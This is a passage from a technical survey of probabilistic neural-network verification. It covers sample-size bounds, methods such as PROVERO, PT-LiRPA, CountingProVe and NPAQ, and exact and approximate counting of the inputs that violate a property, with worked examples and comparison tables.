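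Larger networks add up many more rounded numbers, often in an order that depends on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the rule on one machine but not on another. A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove a slightly stricter property, such as an output of at least 0.001, so that small errors cannot break the original rule. Without such a precaution, a proof over the real numbers gives little assurance about inputs whose outputs lie almost exactly on the limit.

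### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Suppose an engineer changes the constant in the running example from 0.5 to 0.9. The network still fails at (1, 1), and a verifier gives the same verdict and counterexample. But the violation set shrinks to a small region near that corner, and the violation rate drops from 9.375% to 0.375%. An engineer who sees only the verdict would miss this 25-fold improvement when choosing between the two networks or checking whether retraining has helped.

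Timeouts similarly lose information. A verifier may have proved the property on 99% of the input space when its time runs out, but the competition's rules only allow it to report "unknown". Reporting the violation rate would distinguish all these cases.

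## Replacing "for all inputs" with "for almost all inputs"

An engineer who can accept a small violation rate does not need a proof that covers every input. A weaker guarantee, based on random samples, has two parameters. The tolerated fraction ε is the largest violation rate the engineer will accept. The failure probability δ is the chance that the procedure certifies a network whose violation rate is higher than ε. The guarantee reads:

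with confidence 1 − δ over the procedure's random draws, at most a fraction ε of inputs, under a stated distribution, violate the property

The network and its violation rate are fixed, so only the sampled inputs are random. If 1,000 engineers independently tested the same unacceptable network with δ = 0.001, on average at most one of them would certify it. This does not mean that 99.9% of certified networks are acceptable, since every certificate would be false if people tested only unacceptable networks.

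### Why ε and δ need separate figures

Suppose a bank expects a million loan requests that follow the distribution used in the test. It can choose between a certificate with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1% and one with ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%. Either could be misleadingly advertised as "99.9% safe". Under the first, about 10,000 of the million decisions may break the rule even if the test worked as intended. The second allows only about 1,000, but the procedure may certify a network that exceeds this limit once in every hundred attempts. A bank that cannot tolerate 10,000 breaches would need a smaller ε than the first certificate offers, because lowering δ does not change how many breaches are allowed.

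### The zero-failure test

The simplest way to obtain such a guarantee is to draw n inputs independently from the stated distribution, run the network on each, and issue a certificate only if all of them comply. If the violation rate is above ε, each input complies with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that all n comply is then below (1 − ε)^n. To keep this at or below δ, choose

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

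For ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, this gives 1,378.1, so 1,379 samples suffice. The table shows how the number grows.

| Tolerated fraction ε | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 135 | 270 |
| 0.005 | 919 | 1,379 | 2,757 |
| 0.000001 | 4.6 million | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |

Increasing confidence takes much less extra work than guaranteeing a lower violation rate. Making δ a thousand times smaller, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only doubles the work, whereas making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies it by about a thousand.

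The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of inputs, because the test uses only the verdict on each sample. A classifier with 138 million parameters needs the same 1,379 runs as the running example, although each run takes longer. The test also works on a network whose weights are secret. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, use sampling because it applies to any network and any input distribution, while earlier methods restricted one or the other.

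A network can meet the tolerance and still fail the test. When the constant in the running example is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the violation rate is 0.375%, which is below the 0.5% tolerance. But 1,379 random inputs would include at least one violation 99.4% of the time. To pass the test 90% of the time, a network needs a violation rate below about 0.008%, which is about 65 times lower than the tolerance. A failed test yields a counterexample but does not show that the violation rate exceeds ε.

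### Wilks's tolerance limits

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying idea in *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942). Suppose we take n independent measurements of a continuous quantity and want to know how much of the population could lie below the smallest one. Let q be the value that exactly a fraction ε of the population lies below. The smallest measurement exceeds q only if all n measurements do, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^n. This is the same expression as before, and it holds for any continuous distribution.

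The method returns a number rather than a pass-or-fail result when applied to a network's margin. If an engineer draws 1,379 inputs for the original running example, the smallest output will typically be about −0.46. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of inputs give an output below the observed minimum. The true minimum is −0.5, and the method doesn't limit how far below the observed minimum the remaining outputs may fall.

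Nuclear engineers use Wilks's method to check reactor simulations, which can each take a long time to run. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the method became popular because it is simple and fits established regulatory frameworks. The usual requirement is a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, note that this takes as few as 59 runs, but that the resulting limits tend to be well above the true 95th percentile. Lee, who studied predictions of peak fuel-cladding temperature, points out that there is still a 5% risk of setting the limit too low. This risk is δ, and the share of outcomes that may exceed even a correct limit, also 5%, is ε.

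Lee also found that the limit varies a lot between sets of runs, and recommends using the third-highest value or a lower one instead of the highest. The equivalent for a network is to allow a few violations. For ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, a test that permits one violation needs 1,843 samples. An engineer needs the same number for the range from the smallest to the largest observed value to cover 99.5% of the population.

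### Estimating the rate

An engineer who wants to know the violation rate itself, rather than whether it is below ε, can use the share of violations in the sample. Hoeffding's bound limits the error. If p is the true rate and p̂ the observed share among n independent samples, then for any t above 0

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

This bound holds for every p and every n, whereas Themis's margin of error is unreliable when violations are rare. Setting the right-hand side to δ gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²), so an error of at most 0.005 with 99.9% confidence takes 152,019 samples, about 110 times as many as the zero-failure test. The number grows with 1/t² instead of 1/ε because the bound allows for rates near one half, where random fluctuations are largest. In control engineering, *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, by Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, likewise gives an explicit minimum sample size much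 smaller than classical results required.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on one small network. The network's two outputs, taken as a point in the plane, had to lie within 20,000 of the origin for 99.9% of random inputs drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. Both approaches confirmed the requirement, but a bound of Hoeffding's form, which covers the whole distribution of outputs at once, took 3,800,452 samples, while a method closer to the zero-failure test took 12,510.

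The larger sample showed that a radius of about 767 would have been enough. The smaller sample gave a radius of about 16,221, which depends entirely on that sample's most extreme output. However, the radius of 767 covers 99.9% of the larger sample, and the bound allows an error of 0.1 percentage points, so the guarantee for the whole population is only 99.8%.

### Deciding whether the rate is below a threshold

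Many users can accept a few violations and only need to know whether the violation rate is below some threshold θ. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, where η is a small gap chosen by the user. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

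Telling two rates apart takes few samples if they are far apart and many if they are close. PROVERO therefore begins with easy comparisons:

1. Test whether the rate is far below θ. If so, answer "yes".
2. Test whether the rate is far above θ + η. If so, answer "no".
3. If neither test settles the matter, halve both distances and repeat.
4. Once the distances have shrunk to η, compare θ with θ + η directly.

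With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true rate of 0.3, this takes 4,246 samples. Baluta and colleagues' baseline, which estimates the rate first, takes 55 million.

PROVERO, which uses only a network's outputs, was tested on 38 image classifiers, including five with 15 to 50 million units. It answered more than 95% of the robustness questions on the smaller networks and more than 98% on the five large ones. ERAN, a leading bound-propagation verifier at the time, ran out of time on all five. Verifiers have since solved some problems on networks of this size, so that comparison is out of date.

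PROVERO used between 27 and 687 times fewer samples than the baseline. Part of this difference comes from the baseline's loose sample-size formula. With Hoeffding's bound, the baseline would need about 10.6 million samples instead of 55 million, which reduces the factor of 687 to about 130.

A "yes" from PROVERO also guarantees only that the violation rate is at most θ + η. In the experiments with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, that bound is 0.0011, eleven times the threshold θ. The zero-failure test gives the same guarantee with 4,185 samples, while PROVERO used 80,424 on average. The extra samples make PROVERO less likely to reject a network that meets the threshold. A network with a violation rate of exactly 0.0001 would fail the zero-failure test about a third of the time, but PROVERO would accept it with at least 99% probability.

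Each sample took about 0.003 seconds on the large classifiers, so the 6.9 million samples needed for a tolerance of one in a million would take just under six hours.

### Random changes in place of the worst case

The methods so far treat the network as a black box. Another approach starts from bound propagation and relaxes one of its steps. Bound propagation ends with a linear formula that lies below the margin throughout the region:

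margin(x) ≥ a1·x1 + … + an·xn + d

Let μ be the value of this formula at the original input. A verifier subtracts the worst-case drop, r·(|a1| + … + |an|), from μ and checks that the result is still positive. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, replace only this last step. They assume that the changes to the inputs are random, independent of one another and symmetric around zero. A more general form of Hoeffding's bound then shows that the share of changes that make the formula zero or negative is at most

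exp(−μ² / (2r²·(a1² + … + an²)))

The linear formula is still sound, so the method needs no samples and no δ. It gives an upper bound on the violation rate under the assumed noise.

In the earlier example of an image with 150,528 numbers and weights of ±0.01, the worst change of 1/255 per number lowered the output by 5.9. Under random changes of the same size, the output falls by more than 0.065 in at most one case in 10,000. Random changes cancel much less when there are only a few inputs, and for the two inputs of the running example the method gives no improvement at this tolerance.

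The gains in practice were much smaller than this factor of 90. With ε = 0.0001, Weng and colleagues certified radii up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case method did on networks that classify handwritten digits. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the gains were 15.8% and 10.6%. The linear formula probably limits the gains, because it has to hold on the whole region and becomes looser as the region grows. On the first CIFAR-10 network, reducing the guaranteed share of compliant inputs from 99.99% to 5% increased the radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265, which supports this explanation.

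Weng and colleagues call 99.99% a "confidence", but it is 1 − ε, the share of noisy inputs on which the decision is guaranteed to stay the same.

Their results for normally distributed noise have a more serious problem. They limit the noise so that each pixel stays within the radius 99.7% of the time, because the linear formula is valid only within that radius. A digit image has 784 pixels, and if the noise is independent across pixels, all of them stay within the radius about 12% of the time. The formula gives no guarantee for the other 88% of noisy images, so a figure of 99.99% does not follow.

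### Sampling inside the verifier

PT-LiRPA relaxes an earlier step, in which the verifier calculates the lowest and highest values, l and u, that the sum inside a ReLU can take. The verifier needs these values to enclose an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In deep networks the calculated ranges are often much too wide, which loosens every later bound. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) instead run random inputs from the region through the network and use the smallest and largest sums they observe as l and u. They leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

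This is the step that loses soundness, because an observed range is never wider than the true one and is usually narrower. Suppose a sum z ranges from −1 to 0.75, but its values in a small sample range only from −0.9 to 0.6. The upper line for that ReLU becomes 0.4·(z + 0.9). At z = 0.75, the line gives 0.66 while the ReLU gives 0.75, so the upper bound is too low.

Wilks's result limits the share of inputs for which this happens. PT-LiRPA applies the formula for a one-sided bound to a range with two ends, so with 1,379 samples and ε = 0.005, the failure probability for one ReLU is about 0.8% instead of the intended 0.1%.

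Marzari and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, which they use in their experiments. They widen each observed range by an amount calculated from the gaps between its most extreme values, then claim with at least 99% confidence that the bounds hold for every input in the region. This claim relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest and smallest values in large samples behave. The claim is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity, and it depends on the values thinning out towards their extremes in a particular way.

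Their own small example shows how this can fail. The network's true output range is −33.0 to 18.89, but widening the observed output range gives −34.02 to 18.83, which misses the top of the true range. The complete method samples only the inner ranges and then applies the linear relaxation. It gives about −34.9 to 24.3, which contains the true range. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, gives −42 to 24.3 without sampling.

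On seven networks for digits and CIFAR-10 images, sampling raised the average certified radius to between 1.6 and 3.6 times CROWN's. With three newer verifiers on one digit network, the factor was at least 1.5. The paper also reports radii up to 3.31 times PROVEN's, giving the confidence for both methods as "at least 99%". This comparison confuses ε with δ, because PROVEN's percentage is a share of inputs, while PT-LiRPA's is the confidence in a claim about all inputs.

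Marzari and colleagues then added the sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions:

| Problems | Ranges | Holds | Fails | Undecided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks, property 3 | calculated | 42 | 3 | 0 | 26 s |
| | sampled | 42 | 3 | 0 | 16 s |
| Lattice networks, two inputs | calculated | 15 | 17 | 0 | 90 s |
| | sampled | 15 | 17 | 0 | 92 s |
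| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | calculated | 69 | 1 | 2 | 1,554 s |
| | sampled | 71 | 1 | 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet classifier | calculated | 15 | 3 | 6 | 1,430 s |
| | sampled | 21 | 3 | 0 | 426 s |

Sampling settled all eight undecided problems and cut the time on the two image sets by about 70%. All eight new answers are "holds", but no exact proof confirms them, so the table does not measure how often the method is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from a digit network, where an exact solver could calculate the true range of each of the ten outputs. PT-LiRPA's ranges contained all ten true ranges and were narrower than the standard verifier's.

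### Errors that void the guarantee

The formulas assume that the network, the region and the number of samples are fixed before sampling begins, and that the samples are drawn independently. Breaking any of these conditions can invalidate a certificate without any visible sign.

Suppose an engineer draws 1,379 inputs for the running example and finds about 129 violations. The engineer excludes a tiny disc around each violation and certifies the rest of the square because every remaining sample complies. The violation rate in the certified region is still almost 9.4%. The remaining samples had to comply because the engineer chose the region to exclude every sample that didn't. To test the region, the engineer needs to draw fresh samples after choosing it.

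Sometimes an engineer can reuse samples by drawing more of them at the start. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use a formula that charges for every number fitted to the data:

n ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + k)

Here k is the number of fitted numbers and e is about 2.718. The formula applies when the fitting is a convex optimisation problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. One example is finding the smallest ball that contains all the sampled outputs of an aircraft network. The ball has five numbers for its centre and one for its radius, so for ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001 the formula requires 4,084 samples instead of 1,379. Fitting the excluded discs is not a convex problem, so the engineer would need fresh samples for that case.

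Testing many regions makes a false certificate more likely. If 1,000 regions all have violation rates just above ε, and each test has δ = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 63%. Dividing δ by the number of tests keeps the overall risk at or below 0.001. As the table of sample sizes shows, this only doubles the samples per region, to 2,757, so the correction is practical for methods that certify an input space box by box. An engineer who keeps retraining and retesting a network until it passes needs the same correction.

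PROVERO makes this correction by dividing δ by the largest number of tests it might run. PT-LiRPA corrects for the number of ReLUs but not for the number of subproblems. During branch and bound, it samples new ranges for every subproblem, and a "holds" answer depends on all of them. The stated confidence is still the same as for a single set of ranges, so it becomes less reliable the more splits a problem needs.

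Dependent draws reduce the effective sample size. Suppose an engineer picks 14 random inputs and tests 100 variations of each, so similar that all 100 nearly always get the same result. These 1,400 tests give little more evidence than 14 independent ones, although 1,400 independent tests would be enough for ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001. A network with a violation rate of 0.5% would pass about 93% of the time, and the running example, with a rate of 9.375%, would pass about 25% of the time. Successive frames from one drive or several crops of one photograph cause the same problem. So do the inputs that a local search such as Aequitas generates, since each is a small step from the last.

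## Measuring how much of the input space violates a property

An estimate from random samples has a fixed margin of error, such as half a percentage point. This is enough to tell a violation rate of 3% from one of 8%, but not one in a million from zero. Other methods calculate the rate from the network or steer the sampling towards violations. They usually take longer, but some give limits on the rate that hold with certainty.

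### The counting problem

The running example's violation set has corners at (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.75) and (1, 1). The diagonal x1 = x2 divides it into two triangles with areas of 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to the violation rate of 3/32, or 9.375%.

Marzari and colleagues call the general problem #DNN-Verification, where "#" is the usual prefix for counting problems. Given a network, a precondition and a description of the bad outputs, the task is to count the inputs that meet the precondition and produce a bad output. The count is finite because they place the inputs on a grid. With two decimal places, the running example has 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points, of which 950 (9.31%) violate the rule. With three decimal places, the violation rate is 9.37%.

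### Why counting is harder than deciding

Marzari and colleagues prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting how many solutions exist, where each proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

The proof reuses the translation from 3-SAT but restricts every network input to 0 or 1, which avoids the earlier problem with values such as 0.5. Each way of setting the variables to true or false then corresponds to exactly one input, so the number of violating inputs equals the number of solutions to the formula. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" is true for seven of the eight possible settings, and the matching network gives the bad output on the same seven inputs. A fast method for counting violating inputs would therefore also be a fast method for counting the solutions of any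 3-SAT formula, and that counting problem is a standard #P-complete problem.

Even a rough count of violating inputs is hard to guarantee if its error must be proportional to the true count. A count that is always within a factor of two of the truth is zero exactly when no violating input exists, so computing it would also determine whether one exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Random sampling avoids this difficulty because its error is absolute, but getting a small relative error takes many samples when violations are rare. For example, estimating a violation rate of one in a million to within 10% of its value, with 99% confidence, takes roughly 670 million samples.

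### Exact counting by repeated splitting

The exact method of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary verifier and starts with the whole input region as one box:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violating input. If not, its violation rate is 0.
2. Ask whether the box contains a compliant input. If not, its violation rate is 1.
3. If it contains both, cut it in half and repeat from step 1 for each half.
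4. When no mixed boxes remain, add up the sizes of the boxes with rate 1.

Suppose this procedure has cut the running example into 16 squares with sides of 0.25. Ignoring edges, 14 of them contain no violations, and the one in the top right corner contains only violations. The square to its left is mixed, because the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 cuts it in two. The violation rate is therefore between 1/16 and 2/16, or 6.25% and 12.5%. Cutting the mixed square into four gives one violating square, one compliant square and two mixed ones, which narrows the range to between 7.81% and 10.94%. Each further round halves the undecided area and doubles the number of mixed squares, until the squares are as small as the grid spacing.

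The work grows much faster with more inputs. With five inputs, halving every side of a box produces 32 smaller boxes, and a boundary through the middle typically crosses about 16 of them. Each halving of the undecided volume then multiplies the number of mixed boxes by 16 instead of 2. A program that only checks whether the property holds can stop at the first counterexample, but one that measures how much of the input space violates it has to resolve every box.

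Marzari and colleagues' exact counter took 196 to 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. It had not finished after 24 hours on any of the larger networks they tried, including the aircraft networks. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) made exact counting faster with tighter linear bounds and a graphics processor that handles many boxes at once. The resulting program, ProVe_SLR, finished three aircraft networks in 4.6 to 12.4 hours and four robot-steering networks with nine or thirteen inputs in 3.2 to 5.7 hours. Having more inputs did not make the robot networks slower, probably because the properties allow most of a robot's sensor readings to vary only slightly.

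### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the approximate method of Marzari and colleagues, counts exactly in only one small box and scales the result up:

1. Sample violating inputs in the current box and find their median along one input variable.
2. Cut the box at the median, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep.
4. Repeat until the box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, multiply the number of violating grid points in the last box by 2^s and divide by the number of grid points in the original region.

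Every violating input has a probability of 2^−s of surviving s coin tosses, wherever the cuts fall, so multiplying by 2^s gives the true rate on average. But individual runs can be far from this average if the cuts are badly placed. Cutting the running example at x1 = 0.5 leaves all the violations on the right, so a run with this one cut returns either 0% or 18.75%, with equal probability. With a cut at the median instead, the run returns 9.375% whichever side the coin selects.

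To get a guaranteed lower bound, CountingProVe multiplies each estimate by 2^−β, for a small positive β, and reports the lowest result of t runs. The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The average of the reduced estimate is 2^−β times the true rate, so a single run exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^−β. The reported value is too high only if all t runs are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

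To get an upper bound, CountingProVe calculates a lower bound on the share of compliant inputs and subtracts it from 100%. Marzari and colleagues give the confidence for the resulting range as 1 − 2^−7, or 99.2%, but that figure applies to each end separately. Either end could be wrong, so the confidence that both are right is only 1 − 2 × 2^−7, or about 98.4%. Increasing t from 350 to 383 would raise it to 99%.

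The table shows some of their results. In the name of an aircraft network, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until loss of vertical separation.

| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe | Time for CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network 2_20 | 2 | 20.78%, in 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| Random network 2_56 | 2 | 55.22%, in 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
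| Random network 5_09 | 5 | unfinished after 24 h | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| Random network 10_76 | 10 | unfinished after 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| Aircraft 2.1, property 2 | 5 | unfinished after 24 h | 0.45–5.01% | 246 min |

The number β controls a trade-off between time and precision. On network 2_56, using β = 1.5 and five runs took only 32 seconds at the same nominal confidence, but gave a range from 19.39% to 84.35%. Nearly all of this width comes from the deliberate reduction, since 2^−1.5 times the true rate is 19.5%.

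The reduction also prevents CountingProVe from showing that a violation rate is very small. With β = 0.02, it lowers the estimated share of compliant inputs by 1.4% of its value, so when nearly all inputs comply, the upper bound on the violation rate is at least about 1.4 percentage points too high, even with perfect cuts. Property 3 holds on the first five aircraft networks, so their true violation rate is zero, but the upper bounds were between 2.26% and 2.88%.

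### What the extra hours add

For aircraft network 2.1, plain sampling does better than CountingProVe. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) drew one million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found that 99.25% complied, so the violation rate is near 0.75%. By Hoeffding's bound, the error is at most 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. CountingProVe produced a range about 14 times as wide and took nearly 25,000 times as long, though on a different computer. Both methods give probabilistic results and weight inputs by volume, so CountingProVe's extra four hours brought no benefit here.

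Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli use a small network with three inputs to defend the methods that need more computation. One million random samples contained no violation, but ProVe_SLR calculated a violation rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average, and none about 30% of the time. Reporting the rate as 0% was a mistake, but the sample did support the claim, with 99% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.00046%. An exact count also proves that a violation exists, and it has no probability of failure. CountingProVe does not reliably offer either advantage, because it also has to find violations by sampling before it can place its cuts well.

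### Counting the solutions of a formula

Some networks allow approximate counts whose error is proportional to the answer, however rare the violations are. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, do this for binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose units have only two possible outputs. Their program, NPAQ, translates the network and the property into a logical formula with one solution for each input to be counted. It then estimates the number of solutions:

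1. Use a random hash function to sort all possible solutions into a large number of buckets.
2. With a solver, list every solution in one bucket.
3. Multiply the number found by the number of buckets.

If there are 2^20 buckets and one of them contains 40 solutions, NPAQ estimates a total of about 42 million. CountingProVe also counts violations in a small part of the input space and scales up, but its boxes follow the geometry of that space, so one box can hold far more violations than its neighbour. NPAQ's random hash function spreads the solutions almost evenly across the buckets, wherever they lie in the input space, so NPAQ can guarantee with confidence 1 − δ that its estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count.

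The problem can still be very hard to solve. Baluta and colleagues produced 1,056 formulas from 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. The solving time did not depend on the size of the count.

NPAQ's counts showed that two defences based on adversarial training left networks with more adversarial examples than ordinary training did. For networks with a trojan, a hidden pattern that triggers an attacker's chosen label, the attack's success rate on test images could differ considerably from its rate over all possible images containing the pattern. NPAQ also counted how often changing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, altered a network's prediction. However, these counts apply only to binarised networks. Converting an ordinary network into a binarised one generally changes which inputs violate a property, so a count for the binarised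 network does not hold for the original.

### Very rare violations

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each of which takes few samples to measure. Physicists used it in the 1950s to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks:

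1. Draw a set of random inputs and calculate the margin of each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the inputs kept until the set is back to its original size.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the point where the rule fails.

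In the version of the running example with the constant 0.9, the violation rate is 0.375%. One input in ten has an output below about 0.42, and one in ten of those has an output below about 0.06. Of that last group, 37.5% have an output below 0. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.00375, the correct rate. A violation rate of one in 100 billion would need only eleven stages that each keep one input in ten.

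If the property holds, the threshold never reaches the value that marks a violation. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the estimate falls below a preset minimum and report the estimate as zero. In one experiment, this minimum was about 10^−109.

One test of multilevel splitting used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties fail. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample for each of these and estimated that none of the input space violates the other 328. It typically took about 3 seconds, whereas 10 billion plain samples took about 3 minutes and missed the eight rarest kinds of violation. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

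These estimates have no stated failure probability. They are accurate only if the random moves in step 4 spread the copies properly over all inputs below the threshold, and they could miss a small pocket of violations surrounded by high margins. They agreed closely with plain sampling where violations were common enough for plain sampling to work, but this doesn't test their accuracy in the rarest cases. Any counterexample found along the way still proves that the property fails.

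Estimated violation rates can also show side effects of training. Webb and colleagues tracked these rates for a digit classifier while a training method made it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The rate for changes of up to 0.2 also fell, but the rate for changes of up to 0.3 began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

Exact counting can be stopped early and still give a useful result, as the squares in the running example show. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this into a general method:

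1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability under the chosen input distribution.
2. Use bound propagation to check whether each box is entirely compliant or entirely violating.
3. Add the probability of each violating box to the lower bound on the violation rate, and subtract that of each compliant box from the upper bound.
4. Split the other boxes and return to step 1.

The true rate always lies between the two bounds, so users can stop whenever the range is narrow enough. The bounds hold with certainty, except for possible rounding errors, which the program does not yet take into account. The inputs can follow any distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. With suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, the bounds eventually meet, provided that outputs exactly on the limit have probability zero.

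The next table compares their ranges for property 2 with the exact counts from ProVe_SLR. Their computer was less powerful and had no graphics processor.

| | Aircraft network 4.3 | Aircraft network 4.9 | Aircraft network 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Range after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Range after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
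| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact count | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

CountingProVe needed about four hours to give ranges of 1.3–3.61% for network 4.3 and 0.10–2.61% for network 4.9. Boetius and colleagues got narrower ranges in one minute, and their ranges are certain to contain the true value. Certain ranges still take more computation than ranges estimated by sampling. For networks 4.3 and 5.8, one million samples would give a narrower range than an hour of branch and bound does. For network 4.9, the lower bound from branch and bound was still 0 after a minute, although about 4,600 random inputs would include a violation 99.9% of the time.

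The range also narrows more slowly as the program runs. If each halving of the range takes 16 times as many boxes, running the program for one hour instead of ten seconds, which is 360 times longer, should narrow the range by a factor of about 4.3. The range for network 4.3 actually narrowed by a factor of 4.4, and the ranges for the other two networks narrowed by factors of about 5 and 16.

The same bounds can show whether a network satisfies rules that combine several probabilities, such as the four-fifths guideline. Suppose the selection rate is between 30% and 31% for women and between 40% and 42% for men. The ratio is then at most 0.31/0.40, or 0.775, so the network fails the 0.8 test even though neither rate is known exactly. On a set of small fairness problems, Boetius and colleagues' program took a median of 4 seconds, against 44 for an earlier program, FairSquare. They also measured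 how often small input changes lead to each of the five advisories in one aircraft network. This took an average of 21 seconds per problem, while an earlier program, SpaceScanner, needed 33 minutes on similar problems.

To find the method's limits, the researchers built a series of income-prediction networks from US census data and tested the four-fifths ratio between the sexes. With up to seven input variables, the program finished in under 30 minutes. With eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it took more than an hour. The number of units made little difference. With four variables, a network of 10,000 units took about as long to check as one with ten. This may not hold in general, because the larger networks were no better at predicting income and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

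### Cutting where the boundary lies

Halving a box puts the cut at the midpoint, regardless of where the violations are. In the version of the running example with the constant 0.9, every violating input has x2 above 0.95. One cut at x2 = 0.95 separates 95% of the square from all the violations, whereas halving four times along x2 separates only 93.75%.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to choose better cuts. The method draws random inputs from a box, preferably ones whose outputs are close to the limit, and fits a regression tree to them, which divides the box with straight cuts, each at a chosen value of one input. Bound propagation then checks every piece. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so the bounds are still certain. Li and colleagues call the pieces probabilistic hulls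 because each piece's probability is easy to calculate when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

On nine aircraft networks, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds and produced ranges between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide. ProbStar, an earlier program that works only with ReLU networks, took between 145 and 747 seconds and produced wider ranges on all nine. Part of the time difference arises because ProbStar cannot use a graphics processor, but Li and colleagues' method was also faster when neither program ran in parallel. These rates are not comparable with those in the earlier tables because Li and colleagues use normally distributed inputs and a different version of property 2, in which an output is a violation when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score rather than the highest.

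They also report that branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The version they tested always halves the longest side of a box, which is a simpler rule than the one Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments. The comparison therefore shows that well-placed cuts beat plain halving, but not that hulls beat the best version of branch and bound.

Even with better cuts, networks with many inputs remain difficult. Li and colleagues tested two properties on each of two networks that control a rocket landing, both with nine inputs. The four resulting ranges were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide, although ProbStar's were wider in every case.

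## Enumerating the regions that violate a property

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. A network with a violation rate of 1% may have one violating region or thousands of scattered ones. An engineer needs a list of these regions to retrain the network on its violations, or to hand control to a backup system before an input enters one.

### The enumeration problem

Marzari and colleagues named this problem AllDNN-Verification. Given a network, a precondition and a set of outputs, the task is to find every input that meets the precondition and produces one of those outputs. Other researchers call this set of inputs the preimage of the outputs. The same program can search for the violation set, which is the preimage of the bad outputs, or the compliant inputs, which are the preimage of the allowed ones. Exact enumeration is at least as hard as exact counting, which is #P-hard,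 because adding up the sizes of the regions gives the count.

Practical programs return an approximation, and judging it takes two numbers:

- Coverage is the share of the true set that the returned regions contain.
- Error is the share of the returned regions that lies outside the true set.

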